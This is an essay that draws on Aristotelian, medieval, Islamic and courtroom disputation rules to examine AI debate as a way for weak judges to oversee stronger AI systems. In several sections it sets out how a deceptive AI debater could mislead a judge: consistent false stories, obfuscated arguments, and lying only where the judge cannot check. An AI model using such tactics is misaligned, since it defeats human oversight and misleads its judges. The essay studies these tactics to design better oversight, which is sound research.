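In a companion work, *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle discussed people who break these rules on purpose. He compared contentious arguing to a foul in a race, committed by people who will do anything to win. They all use the same arguments, but he called them quarrelsome if they want only the victory, and sophists if they want a reputation for wisdom that they can turn into money.

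Some of their methods have little to do with logic. A long argument works because it is hard to keep many things in view at once, and a fast argument works because people who fall behind look ahead less. Making the answerer angry also helps. A questioner can switch between two lines of argument so that the answerer has to guard against both. Aristotle says the most unfair trick is to prove nothing and then announce the conclusion as though it followed.

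Other methods rely on arguments that only appear to refute. Aristotle found thirteen types, six that depend on language and seven that do not.

| Fallacy | How the argument misleads |
|---|---|
| *Dependent on language* | |
| Ambiguity | A word has two meanings. Evils "need to be", in the sense that they are inevitable; what needs to be is good; so evils are good. |
| Amphiboly | A phrase has two readings. In "speaking of the silent", either the speaker or the subject may be silent. |
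| Combination | The arguer joins words that belong apart. A seated man has the power to walk, so he can walk while sitting. |
| Division | The arguer separates what belongs together. Five is two and three, so it is both even and odd. |
| Accent | A different pronunciation produces a different word. This is easier to do with written texts than in conversation. |
| Form of expression | Grammar suggests the wrong kind of thing. "Flourishing" looks like an action, as "cutting" is, but means a condition. |
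| *Independent of language* | |
| Accident | The arguer treats a thing and its attribute as the same. Coriscus is different from Socrates, and Socrates is a man, so Coriscus is different from a man. |
| Dropped qualification | Something true in one respect becomes true without limit. What does not exist is an object of opinion, so what does not exist is. |
| Ignorance of refutation | The contradiction is only apparent. Two is double and not double, because it is double of one but not of three. |
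| Consequent | The arguer reverses an "if". Rain makes the ground wet, the ground is wet, so it has rained. |
| Begging the question | The arguer counts the point at issue among the premises. |
| False cause | After deriving something impossible, the arguer blames a premise that did not produce it. |
| Many questions | One question contains several, such as whether a thing is good or bad when part of it is good and part bad. |

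Aristotle then traced all thirteen fallacies to ignorance of what a refutation is, since each violates some part of the definition. A real refutation contradicts the thesis itself and not just its wording, in the same respect, relation, manner and time. It must also follow necessarily from what the answerer has granted, without assuming the point at issue.

The answerer's main defence against the fallacies of language is again to distinguish between meanings. Aristotle observed that answerers often notice an ambiguity but keep quiet, because opponents ask so many ambiguous questions that objecting to each one would seem obstructive. He advised answerers to object anyway, and wrote that giving a single answer to two questions "is the death of discussion".

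Some of Aristotle's advice to answerers is less honest. Against contentious opponents, he allowed replies that only look like solutions. On subjects where opinion is divided, he recommended changing the terminology, which an answerer can easily do unnoticed, because it makes the position irrefutable. His rules elsewhere are meant to prevent this same shift of meaning, which shows how little he expected people to follow them once both sides wanted to win.

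### The master's determination

Medieval universities made disputation a regular exercise, and students had to show skill in it to earn a degree. An opponent argued against a position, a respondent answered the arguments, and a master then gave a reasoned solution to the question, called a determination. CLT's *Medieval Disputation* quotes a definition in which the participants supply conflicting arguments from reason and authority, and the master must then reach a solution, an act that confirms him in his office.

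From the 1230s, theology masters held disputations called quodlibets twice a year, at which anyone in the audience could propose a question. According to an article on the website Brewminate, participants argued for and against on the first day, and the master gave his resolution on a second occasion. Read (2009), in *Obligations and Disputations*, lists the stages of another type of disputation, about a sophism, or logical puzzle: a hypothesis, proofs and disproofs, the question and its resolution, replies to the opposing arguments, and then the determination.

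In the AI debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge only has to name a winner. Suppose the judge in their holiday example picks Bali. Someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the judge believed that an expedited passport takes two weeks or just likes warm places. A determination would have to give the judge's reason and answer the objection about the passport. If it mentioned only the weather, a reader would see that the judge had skipped the objection. By comparing many determinations, a developer could also find out whether a judge always skips the same kind of objection.

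A master also answered the question itself, and he could accept a conclusion while rejecting a bad argument for it. A judge who can only choose between two debaters cannot record that distinction, and may reward the one who performed better.

The judge's duty to give reasons has limits, however. A judge who favours long speeches will probably find a more respectable reason for the verdict. Missing replies are easier to detect than insincere ones, so most of the benefit comes from the duty to answer objections. A debater could exploit even that duty by raising more objections than the judge has time to answer. In training, the reward depends only on the verdict, so written reasons have no effect unless someone reads them and can overturn the verdict.

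The biggest difference is that the master usually knew more than the students, while the judge in an AI debate knows less than the debaters and may be able to explain only why an argument seemed convincing.

### Burley's rules for the respondent

Medieval logicians also practised *obligationes*, or obligations, a form of disputation that did not try to settle anything. The name refers to the special duty the respondent accepted at the start. Treatises on it appeared from the early thirteenth century, and undergraduates studied it as part of logic. Read notes that no record of an actual session survives, only discussions of the theory.

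In the most common form, *positio*, the opponent first posits a claim, the *positum*, which is usually false. If the respondent admits it, he must uphold it until the exercise ends. The opponent then puts forward further claims one at a time, and the respondent must concede, deny or doubt each one. According to Uckelman's *Interactive Logic in the Middle Ages* (2012), the fourteenth-century logician William of Ockham also let the respondent distinguish a claim's senses.

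The standard rules come from Walter Burley, who wrote his treatise around 1302 as a master at Oxford:

1. The respondent must concede whatever follows from the positum together with everything he has already conceded and the opposite of everything he has denied.
2. He must deny whatever conflicts with these.
3. Any other claim is "irrelevant", and he answers it according to the facts. He concedes it if he knows it to be true, denies it if he knows it to be false, and otherwise doubts it.

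The opponent ends the exercise by calling "*Cedat tempus*" ("Time's up"), and the participants examine whether the respondent answered correctly only after that. Uckelman traces Burley's description of the two roles almost exactly to *Topics*. In that description, the opponent tries to make the respondent grant impossible things that the positum does not require, and the respondent tries to show that any impossibility comes from the positum and not from him.

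The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a modern example. The opponent posits that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania. He then says that Atlanta is south of the Mason-Dixon Line, which forms Pennsylvania's southern border. This neither follows from the positum nor contradicts it, so the respondent concedes it because he knows it is true. The opponent next says that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line. This is false, but it follows from the positum and the first concession, so the respondent must concede it too.

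If the opponent reverses the order, both answers change. The claim about the capital is false and now irrelevant, so the respondent denies it. He must then deny that Atlanta is south of the line, even though that is true, because it conflicts with the positum and his first denial together.

A respondent who follows these rules never contradicts himself, provided that the positum could be true. Granting a claim that follows from his commitments cannot make them inconsistent, and neither can denying a claim that conflicts with them. If a claim neither follows from his commitments nor conflicts with them, he can consistently grant or deny it, so he can answer according to whether it is true. At every point, his commitments could all be true together, although some may in fact be false.

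### How to make a respondent grant anything

Burley's rules allow an opponent who starts from a known falsehood to obtain any claim that is compatible with it. Call the positum *p* and the claim that the opponent wants *q*:

1. The opponent posits *p*, which is false but possible, and the respondent admits it.
2. The opponent puts forward "not-*p* or *q*". An "or" statement is true if either part is true, and not-*p* is true because *p* is false. If the statement is irrelevant, the respondent therefore concedes it as a known truth. If it happens to follow from *p*, he has to concede it anyway.
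3. The opponent puts forward *q*. The respondent has accepted *p*, which rules out not-*p*, and has conceded that not-*p* or *q* holds. It follows that *q* holds, so he must concede it.

Let *p* again be that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and let *q* be that Atlanta lies by the sea. The respondent concedes that either Atlanta is not the capital of Pennsylvania or it lies by the sea, because the first part is true. Together with *p*, this commits him to *q*. He therefore has to concede that an inland city lies by the sea, even though he has broken no rule and contradicted nothing he said.

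The order of the questions matters here too. If the opponent had first asked whether Atlanta lies by the sea, the respondent would have denied it as irrelevant and false. He would then also have had to deny the "or" statement, because it conflicts with *p* and the denial of *q* taken together.

Scholars have used this result against the theory that positio was a way to reason about what would follow if something false were true, since making Atlanta the capital of Pennsylvania would not move it to the coast. Others think that the purpose was to practise consistency, or that the modern thesis defence grew out of positio, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that nobody has fully explained it. An anonymous treatise describes positio as training in paying attention to what one has granted and denied, and Read believes this account. The treatise compares a good respondent to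 a liar, who needs a good memory to avoid contradicting himself.

Roger Swyneshed, writing in the early 1330s, made the task easier by testing each claim against the positum alone. The respondent no longer has to remember his earlier answers, and their order no longer matters, but he may end up conceding an inconsistent set of claims. In Swyneshed's example, the respondent is sitting in Oxford and admits the positum that he is in Rome or running. When the opponent puts the positum forward, he concedes it, and he then concedes that he is not in Rome and that he is not running. Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three cannot. A judge who compared a debater's statements only in pairs would miss the contradiction, so somebody needs to check the record of commitments as a whole.

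*Elenchus* (2026) adapts *obligationes* for AI, with an AI system as the opponent and a person as the respondent. The system records the person's commitments and denials, and any tensions between them. Unlike in the medieval form, the person proposes the claims. The AI system tests the person's position in order to strengthen it. This could help someone arrive at a coherent view, but that view may still be false.

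### Clarification and consistency in AI debate

Applying these duties to AI debate is again an inference. The duty to distinguish a word's senses seems most useful against arguments that shift its meaning. In the physics debate about the melting iceberg, the critic could ask whether "displacement" covers the air bubble as well as the ice. The proposer would have to choose, and if a later step relied on the other sense, the critic could point to the recorded answer. The judge could then compare the two passages without knowing much physics. Cross-examination between AI debaters also relies on holding debaters to their earlier answers.

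Distinctions drawn late in a debate are harder to handle. The transcript shows when a debater drew a distinction but not when it noticed the ambiguity, and under a tight character limit an honest debater will often have to postpone such details. It is probably better to let the debater correct itself and redo every step that relied on the term's old sense than to make it lose.

Giving the judge the right to say "I do not understand" would be safer than giving it to a debater, because the judge has no side to protect and a debater might pretend to be confused.

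Recorded commitments are much less effective against a consistent false story. An expert who quotes a character's vow to stay on a planet and leaves out the later departure, as in the reading experiments by Michael and colleagues, does not contradict himself. Burley's third rule does not help here. It makes the respondent tell the truth about anything irrelevant, but a fact that contradicts the positum is relevant, so he has to deny it even though it would expose the falsehood.

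Consistency can still help a critic because defending one false claim commits the proposer to others. Someone who maintains that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania must also deny that Harrisburg is the only capital, and a judge can look that up. The critic can keep drawing consequences until the proposer has to deny something the judge can check. If the critic never finds such a consequence, the false claim goes unrefuted.

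Burley's trick itself would not work on a deceptive debater. Burley's respondent grants "not-*p* or *q*" because he knows that *p* is false, and by granting it he indirectly admits this. A debater that defends *p* as true would say that not-*p* is false, and would grant the statement only if it also wanted to assert *q*. It could therefore choose which falsehoods to add to its account.

Aristotle thought that people who know nothing about a subject can examine someone who claims to know it, by asking about consequences that any expert must know. This tests for ignorance, so a capable AI debater could still deceive a weak judge by answering all such questions correctly and lying only about what the judge cannot check.

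Aristotle's rule about general claims would make the problem of obfuscated arguments worse. In the false proof that a large number is prime, the proposer could show the judge ten ranges that contain no factor and then demand that the critic name an exception. The critic cannot name one, so it would have to either grant that none of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor or appear ill-tempered. Ten ranges picked at random would miss the false sub-claim 99% of the time.

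Burley's rules would not expose the error either. The claim that the number is prime is impossible, though not obviously so, and some medieval writers accepted such claims as posita. Each of the 1,000 sub-claims follows from it, so a respondent would have to concede them all, including those whose truth he does not know. Outside the exercise, he would honestly answer "I doubt it" to many of them.

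Aristotle remarked that reasoning needs only a few premises. A limit on the number of premises inspired by this remark would exclude both this argument and a true one with as many premises.

Aristotle's standard for a solution requires identifying the point on which the false conclusion depends, which the critic cannot do. In *On Sophistical Refutations*, he also allowed the answerer to respond to a valid argument that has a false conclusion by showing that the conclusion is false. The fast tests for composite numbers do this, but on many questions that people would want AI systems to debate, neither the critic nor the judge may have independent evidence that the conclusion is false.

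His remark about Zeno suggests that a judge might reject a conclusion even when nobody can find the flaw in the argument for it. Rejecting Zeno's conclusion that nothing moves is safe, because everyone has seen things move. A judge who knows little about the question has no comparable reason to reject the conclusion, and a rule that let the judge reject it anyway would defeat sound arguments as easily as flawed ones.

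## Permitted objections in Islamic disputation theory

The Islamic discipline of *ādāb al-baḥth wa-l-munāẓara* ("protocols of inquiry and disputation"), which the logician and jurist Shams al-Dīn al-Samarqandī founded around 1300, permits debaters three objections. One of them allows a debater to reject an argument even if nobody has found its flaw. The objector must show that the same argument would also prove something that both sides know to be false.

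### From law and theology to a general method

Muslim scholars worked out their law, theology and grammar in frequent disputes. According to Rahman and Young's *Argumentation and Arabic Philosophy of Language* (2022), these disputes followed regular patterns by the eighth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical Supplement* dates the first full theories to around 900. Theologians wrote them to defend Islam in religious disputes, and jurists later built on them. By the eleventh century, some legal manuals contained well over 300 patterns of argument and reply.

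In the thirteenth century the jurist Burhān al-Dīn al-Nasafī taught a much more compact method. *Islamic Disputation Theory* (Miller) was the first work to show that al-Nasafī's pupil al-Samarqandī adapted this method for use in any subject. *The Development of Dialectic and Argumentation Theory in Post-Classical Islamic Intellectual History* (Karabela, 2011) describes the result as a fusion of the separate debate styles of theologians, poets, grammarians, philosophers and jurists. Al-Samarqandī's treatise ends with three worked problems. The third, from law, is probably the hardest, according to *Al-Samarqandī's Third Masʾala* (Young, 2018).

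Other scholars wrote about 50 commentaries and glosses on the treatise, as well as textbooks of their own. *The Art of Debate in Islam* (Arif, 2020) includes a full translation of one short textbook, by the Ottoman professor and judge Taşköprüzade (1495–1561). He defines disputation as an investigation by two opposing sides that aims to discover the truth. A later Ottoman author, Saçaklızâde, claimed that this aim set the discipline apart from the older *jadal* (dialectic), which he thought was more concerned with winning. Young (2022) disagrees in *Responses to ADAB Team's Preliminary Questions*, because the older writers also presented their methods as ways to find the truth, although debaters could abuse either kind.

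### Claimant and questioner

The claimant defends a thesis and carries the burden of proof. The questioner raises objections and, at first, has nothing to prove. If the claimant is only reporting someone else's view, the questioner can ask him to show that he has reported it correctly, but nothing more.

The required strength of a proof depends on the subject. Al-Samarqandī ranked the sciences by the strength of their evidence, with grammar near the bottom, law a little higher and geometry at the top. In law, a high probability is enough, and the questioner may not demand a strict demonstration unless the claimant has promised to give one.

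Young sets out an example of a session in which all three objections occur. Simplified a little, and with a bridge as its subject, it could run like this:

1. A asks for B's opinion, and B states that the town bridge is safe for lorries.
2. A asks for a proof. B answers that engineers tested the bridge and that bridges that pass their test are safe.
3. A does not accept that the engineers tested it. B produces a signed test record.
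4. A replies that the mill bridge passed the same test and later collapsed under a lorry. B answers that a flood had damaged the mill bridge in the meantime, and that no flood has reached this one.
5. A grants that the test counts in B's favour, but argues that the bridge is unsafe because its main beam is cracked.
6. The roles now switch. B does not accept that the beam is cracked, and A points to a dark line in a photograph of it.
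7. B shows that the same kind of line appears in photographs of a new beam that is certainly sound. A has no answer, and B's thesis stands.

### Asking for proof of a premise

In the third move, A uses *manʿ*, which means refusing to accept a premise without proof. He may do this only if the premise is not evident and he has not already granted it. He may give a reason for his doubt but need not. B must then prove the premise, remind A that it is evident or already granted, or prove the thesis in some other way.

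Attacking A's reason for doubting the premise usually does not help B. Suppose A adds that the engineers may have been on strike that year. Showing that there was no strike would not prove that they tested the bridge, because something else could have stopped them. Refuting A's reason is enough only if there is no other possible reason to doubt the premise.

Taşköprüzade counts *ḥall*, which means locating the exact error, as a special form of this objection. Nobody can locate the error in an obfuscated argument.

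The questioner may offer a proof against a premise only after the claimant has argued for it. Writers called a premature proof *ghaṣb*, "usurpation", because the questioner takes over the claimant's role, and Taşköprüzade warned that it leads to disorder. Young adds that the proper order matters because a questioner who starts with certain objections can implicitly grant premises that he should have tested first.

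The terms vary between sources. Taşköprüzade calls the first objection *munāqaḍa*, but in Miller's account of the older legal dialectic, the same word means a charge of inconsistency, which is closer to the second objection.

### Rejecting the proof as a whole

The second objection is *naqḍ*, literally "demolition". A uses it in the fourth move, when he brings up the mill bridge. He doesn't have to say which part of B's proof is wrong, but he must support the objection with what Taşköprüzade calls a witness. The witness can be a parallel case in which the same proof leads to a conclusion B cannot accept. A may also show that the proof is circular or leads to an infinite regress. If he rejects the proof without such support, he commits *mukābara*, which Arif translates as "obstinacy" or "arrogance", and his objection does not count.

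This changes who has to prove what. After a manʿ, the claimant must still prove his premise even if he refutes the questioner's reason. After a naqḍ, the claimant has already given a proof, so if he refutes the questioner's reason for rejecting it, the questioner must find another. The claimant can refute that reason by pointing out a relevant difference (*farq*) between the two cases, as B does with the flood. He can also accept the unwelcome conclusion, or show that the proof only appears to be circular. Under the Nyāya rules, B might have lost for qualifying a reason after a counterexample.

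Arif reports an example from Saçaklızâde, in which a philosopher argues that the world has always existed:

- Anything that an eternal being causes must itself be eternal.
- An eternal being causes the world.
- So the world has always existed.

The questioner applies the same proof to daily events. They too are effects of an eternal being, so they should be eternal, but everyone can see that they begin and end. The proof therefore fails, though the questioner has not said which premise is false. The philosopher's conclusion that the world is eternal could still be true, but he needs another proof of it.

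Arif places this example under the first objection, although it fits his own description of the second, which includes using the same proof to reach a conclusion known to be false. The proof is short enough for the parties to find the error. Both accept that daily events are effects of an eternal being, so the general premise must be false. If the philosopher had derived that premise in a hundred steps, the daily events would show that at least one step was wrong, but not which one.

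### Proving the opposite

In the fifth move, A turns to *muʿāraḍa*, granting that B has given a proof but offering a proof of the opposite conclusion. A now carries the burden of proof, and B can use all three objections against him. If A denied B's conclusion without giving an argument, this would again be obstinacy.

Muʿāraḍa comes late in most lists of objections because the claimant should first be able to present all his evidence. A questioner who starts with it commits usurpation. Al-Samarqandī gave each objection its own wording so the other party would know at once which kind it was and how to reply.

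Al-Jurjānī (d. 1413) defined obstinacy more broadly, to include arguing to silence the opponent rather than to show the truth, and rejecting something one knows to be true. A judge in an AI debate could see that an objection has no support, but could rarely tell what a debater knows.

### How a debate ends

Taşköprüzade recognised only two outcomes. In *ifḥām*, "silencing", the claimant can no longer defend the thesis. In *ilzām*, "compulsion", the questioner can no longer object, because the claimant's argument has reached a premise that the questioner has to accept. In Arif's translation, such a premise is either necessarily true or widely accepted, but the Arabic text he prints describes the second kind as "accepted by the questioner". A debate can therefore end on a false premise if the questioner accepts it.

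Taşköprüzade argued that one of these outcomes must occur, since neither party can continue forever. A draw is impossible because a claimant who fails to prove the thesis has lost.

The older legal manuals also listed signs that a debate was over, some of which resemble the Indian grounds of defeat. They include contradicting oneself, shifting ground, arguing for something other than the point at issue, and denying what is necessarily true or plain from experience.

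Writers disagreed about when a claimant could change his argument. Molla Fenârî, an Ottoman jurist, let a claimant support a challenged reason with new evidence, but held that the debate ended if the claimant replaced that reason with a different one for the same ruling. Taşköprüzade allowed a claimant to answer a manʿ or a naqḍ with a new proof of the thesis.

Taşköprüzade's textbook closes with nine rules of conduct. A debater should be neither too brief nor long-winded, and should avoid unfamiliar words, ambiguous terms and irrelevant points. He should not attack an argument before he has understood it, and may ask his opponent to repeat it. He should not laugh or shout, look down on his opponent, or debate with people of high rank. The textbook sets no penalties for breaking these rules, and it assigns duties only to the two debaters.

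Young warns that any such theory depends on debaters who are humble and want the truth, and that others will abuse it. Advising a project that wants to revive the method, he asks whether debates should have a referee, and how anyone could guarantee the referee is neutral.

### Refuting an obfuscated argument

No source here discusses AI, so what follows is again an inference. In an AI debate, the proposer would act as the claimant and the critic as the questioner.

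Under the Nyāya rule against false accusations, a critic that named one of the 1,000 ranges in the false primality proof would almost always lose. Manʿ avoids this problem because the critic only asks for proof. This accuses nobody, so the critic can question all 1,000 ranges. The proposer cannot search ranges this wide and has to keep dividing them until it runs out of time. The false argument then fails, because a claimant without a proof loses.

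However, an honest proposer whose 1,000 sub-claims are all true would lose in the same way. A critic gives up nothing by demanding proof, so a dishonest critic would demand it for every sub-claim. If the judge allowed only a few demands, the critic would have to sample sub-claims again, with little chance of picking the false one.

Naqḍ is more promising because it requires the critic to show something. Suppose a proposer claims that a 600-digit number *N* is prime because 2^(*N*−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *N*. To support this, it gives an argument in a hundred steps that only primes pass this test. The critic suspects an error but cannot find it, so it applies the same argument to 341. The judge can check this case with very little arithmetic:

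- 2¹⁰ is 1,024, which is 3 × 341 + 1, so it leaves a remainder of 1.
- 2³⁴⁰ is 2¹⁰ multiplied together 34 times, so it also leaves a remainder of 1.
- According to the proposer's argument, 341 is therefore prime, but it equals 11 × 31.

At least one of the hundred steps must be wrong, so the judge can reject the proof without anyone finding the error, though *N* may still be prime.

Programmers do something similar when they test software. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of the giant function, a reviewer who cannot find the bug can run the function on an input whose correct result is known. A wrong result shows that the function is faulty. At least one recent AI debate protocol also lets the critic attack an argument as a whole, by objecting that its conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the sub-claims.

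A parallel case can expose faulty general reasoning, but it does little against a single false fact. The proof with 1,000 ranges is harder to refute because its error is a false statement about one particular number, *N*. If the critic makes the same 1,000 sub-claims about a number with known factors, one of them is plainly false. The proposer can reply that the corresponding sub-claim about *N* is true, which would be a relevant difference between the two cases, and the judge cannot check whether that difference is real.

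The critic can still attack the judge's reason for accepting the proof. Suppose the judge checks ten ranges at random, finds no factor and is inclined to believe the proposer. The critic chooses two large primes, multiplies them and divides the possible factors of the product into 1,000 ranges in the same way. Ten random checks would almost certainly find no factor of this number either. The critic then reveals the two primes, and the judge can see that the same reasoning would usually lead them to accept a composite number as prime.

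This objection works equally well when *N* is prime, so an honest proposer would need a better proof. Mathematicians have such proofs for primes, but if Barnes and Christiano are right, an honest proposer would have no better argument on many other important questions.

A critic can use naqḍ only if it finds a parallel case that the judge can assess. The judge has to know that the conclusion is false in that case and see that the same proof applies there. For a question about prime numbers or bridges, the critic can choose from many settled cases, but for a new scientific claim there may be no similar case where the judge already knows the answer.

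A dishonest critic could also misuse the objection by inventing a parallel case where a sound proof seems to give a false conclusion. Because the proof is sound, it cannot fully apply there, so the two cases must differ in some relevant way. But the honest proposer has to find this difference, and in a parallel with hundreds of steps that could be as hard as finding the error in an obfuscated argument. The judge should therefore accept only parallels short enough to check in full, like the one with 341.

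Even a successful naqḍ may not settle the debate. Under Taşköprüzade's rules, the proposer could replace each refuted proof with a new obfuscated one, and the critic would need a new parallel for each one. Fenârî's stricter rule would end the debate after the first replacement, but an honest proposer would lose if it had chosen a bad proof of a true conclusion.

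## Evidence, witnesses and juries in court

Taşköprüzade assigned duties only to the two debaters. In common-law trials, which developed in England and spread to its colonies, a third person enforces the rules. In a jury trial, a professional judge decides what evidence the jurors may hear, and the jurors, who are ordinary citizens, decide what happened. The details vary between countries, and the examples here come mainly from US federal law.

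### How the judge filters evidence

Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or delay substantially outweighs its value as proof. Suppose a prosecutor wants to show the jurors twelve colour photographs of a murder victim, although nobody disputes how the victim died. The photographs would prove little and might make the jurors want to punish somebody. The defence lawyer objects, both lawyers argue the point out of the jurors' hearing, and the judge may allow one photograph or none.

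The opponent therefore has to notice the problem, and the judge has to agree. If a lawyer mentions excluded evidence anyway, the judge can tell the jurors to ignore it, punish the lawyer for contempt of court, or restart the trial with new jurors.

Judges also filter expert witnesses. Rule 702, quoted in Hausfeld's *Vetting experts in an adversarial system*, admits experts whose specialised knowledge will help the jury. Since the Supreme Court's Daubert decision of 1993, judges have had to check whether the expert's methods are reliable. Kim (2016) notes in *Adversarial Bias, Litigation, and the Daubert Test* that this strictness is based on the assumption that jurors cannot detect when experts favour the side that hired them.

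The philosopher Larry Laudan would let jurors see all reliable, relevant and non-redundant evidence, except any kind that jurors turn out to overrate. Hedden, in *Should Juries Deliberate?*, thinks this exception applies more often than Laudan suspects, because people make systematic and predictable mistakes. He compares excluding evidence to holding orchestra auditions behind a screen, which improves decisions by withholding information. They disagree largely about how well jurors weigh evidence, and experiments could help to settle that question.

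### Keeping witnesses honest

A witness who knowingly lies under oath about something that matters to the case commits perjury, which carries up to five years in prison under US federal law. A prosecutor has to bring a separate case and prove that the witness knew the statement was false.

This can come too late. In 1678 Titus Oates invented a Catholic plot against the English king and accused a priest named William Ireland, among others. Ireland said that witnesses could place him in Staffordshire at the time. He had not been able to send them even "a scrap of paper" from prison, according to a passage from a history by the legal scholar John Langbein, reproduced in Goodreads' *LANGBEIN Quotes*. They did not appear, and he was convicted and executed. In 1685 another court convicted Oates of perjury, partly for his evidence against Ireland.

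Separating the witnesses can expose a lie during the trial. Either side can ask the judge to keep witnesses out of the courtroom until they testify, so that they cannot adapt their stories to earlier testimony. If a witness breaks this order, the judge can hold them in contempt, bar their testimony, or let the opposing lawyer question them about the breach. In the biblical story of Susanna, two elders claim to have seen her with a lover under a tree. Daniel questions them separately, and one says it was a mastic tree while the other says it was an oak. The method fails if the liars have agreed on every detail the questioner asks about.

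After a witness has testified, the opposing lawyer may cross-examine them, usually with leading questions, which suggest the answer. The judge can stop abusive questions and order the witness to answer proper ones. A witness who refuses risks punishment for contempt, and the judge may strike out their earlier testimony. If a witness answers evasively, usually the only consequence is that jurors trust them less.

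The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Langbein replied that this was only an article of faith. Wigmore himself warned that a lawyer could use cross-examination to make the truth look false.

*Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models this danger. In its model, nobody can forge evidence, but a party can withhold some of it, and the cross-examiner chooses questions to make the court suspect this. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such questions can fail to reduce the court's errors. Suppose that 100 plaintiffs each present a favourable piece of evidence, and that 30 of them are hiding another piece that would defeat their claim. Without cross-examination, the court cannot tell them apart, so it finds for all 100 and makes 30 errors.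 Suppose instead that cross-examiners choose questions that trip up 24 of those 30, but also 24 of the 70 honest plaintiffs. Only half of these 48 plaintiffs are honest, and the plaintiff has the burden of proof, so the court rejects all 48. It wrongly rejects 24 plaintiffs and wrongly accepts six, which is still 30 errors.

Cross-examination has moved the errors from one side to the other without reducing their number. It also discourages plaintiffs from looking for evidence, because evidence is now less likely to win them the case. Fluet and Lanzi found that the remedy is re-examination, in which the witness's own side asks further questions to repair the damage. If re-examination lets 16 of the honest plaintiffs and four of the others win after all, the court makes only 18 errors. Plaintiffs still have less reason to look for evidence, so the overall result depends on whether that effect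 outweighs the reduction in errors.

### What the parties must reveal

American lawyers may not lie but have no duty to volunteer facts that hurt their client's case, according to a Louisiana State University teaching page. Disclosure rules limit this freedom. In civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. In criminal cases, prosecutors must hand over important evidence that favours the defendant, a duty the Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963).

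Judges enforce both duties. If a party to a civil case hides documents, the judge can make it pay the other side's costs, exclude its evidence or even decide the case against it. If a party destroyed electronic records on purpose, the judge may tell the jurors to assume that the records would have hurt its case. In a criminal case, a court can overturn the conviction. Courts can do these things only if somebody finds out that the evidence existed.

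In theory, people might not need such rules. If buyers assume the worst about any product whose quality the seller conceals, all but the worst sellers have a reason to disclose it. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory test in which receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, so senders kept withholding information. Receivers learned to distrust silence only when the experimenters showed them after each round what had been withheld, and behaviour then moved slowly towards full disclosure.

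### Langbein's critique

For centuries, English law forbade criminal defendants to have counsel, and the prosecution seldom used lawyers either. According to Langbein, in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial*, lawyers took over the trial between the 1690s and the 1780s. Larson (2023), in *The Origins of Adversary Criminal Trial in America*, argues that American jurisdictions allowed defence lawyers in trials for serious crimes before English courts, which began to do so only in the 1730s, and piecemeal.

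Langbein thinks the Anglo-American tradition has never satisfactorily justified the "truth-impairing tendencies" of a system that leaves the evidence to partisans. He criticises the system for rewarding combat and wealth. A lawyer can win by concealing evidence or discrediting a truthful witness, and a rich client can pay for more investigation and a better lawyer.

Later work supports the point about wealth. In *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, Demougin and Deffains (2008) compare the adversarial system with an inquisitorial one, in which the state controls the investigation. In their model, the adversarial system delivers any given level of justice at a lower social cost, but each party can investigate only as much as it can afford, which can produce large inequalities. In *Expert Asymmetry*, Granato, Callister and Pang (2026) found that defendants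 in securities lawsuits have an advantage in expert witnesses, and they see this as a reason for courts to appoint more experts themselves.

Defenders of the adversarial system argue that partisans have the strongest reason to find every fact that helps their side, so together they should find more than a neutral official would. Ireland's trial also shows that trials without defence lawyers could go badly wrong. In Shin's model in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, letting the parties make their cases is better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as they are.

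Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither system is always better. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an inquisitorial court averages a neutral sample. Real systems differ less than these models suggest. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) find that continental European courts differ mainly in the parties' role before the trial, the rules of discovery, the judge's involvement and the way courts question witnesses. They reject the common belief that the distinguishing feature is judges gathering the evidence.

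### Experiments with partisans and neutrals

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experiments comparing how well adversarial and inquisitorial courts find facts, including one by Block and colleagues (2000). *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) describes an older experiment that tested whether partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly.

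In the experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in a case about a man who had stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down. They bought facts from the experimenters, at a price that rose with each purchase, and then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Half represented a client and believed that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". The experimenters also set the share of facts that favoured the lawyer's side at 25%, 50% or 75%.

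Partisan lawyers searched harder than neutral ones only when the evidence was against them. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought about 26 facts on average, while the neutral lawyers bought about 20. The partisans then disclosed almost nothing that hurt their client.

Lind and colleagues paired the students' choices to see what a judge would receive. When the facts split 25–75 between the two sides, a pair of neutral lawyers passed on the same split, but two partisans presented about 36–64. When the facts were balanced, both kinds of pair kept them balanced, but a partisan facing a neutral lawyer shifted the split to 60–40 in the partisan's favour. The number of distinct facts that reached the judge did not differ reliably between the systems.

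Lind and colleagues saw some value in this bias towards the weaker side, because the facts that lawyers happen to find may not represent all the evidence. But if the facts are representative, the judge will underestimate the stronger side. The experiment had no verdict, so it cannot show which system leads to more accurate decisions. If AI debaters behave the same way, the debater defending a false answer will usually search harder, and the evidence will look more balanced than it is.

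In *Nothing But the Truth?*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2008) measured accuracy, in a setting much closer to AI debate. Their 324 participants answered mathematics questions with two possible answers. For each question, two participants served as experts and saw the correct answer. One earned 50 cents for every listener who answered correctly, and the other earned the same for every listener who answered wrongly. The listeners knew about these payments but did not know which expert was which.

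In some versions, the experts paid a fine for lying. In others, the experimenters checked their statements and silently replaced false ones, or the experts exchanged reasons in up to three rounds. The table shows, in percentage points, how the experts' honesty differed from their honesty under plain competition, and how the listeners' accuracy differed from that of people who answered alone.

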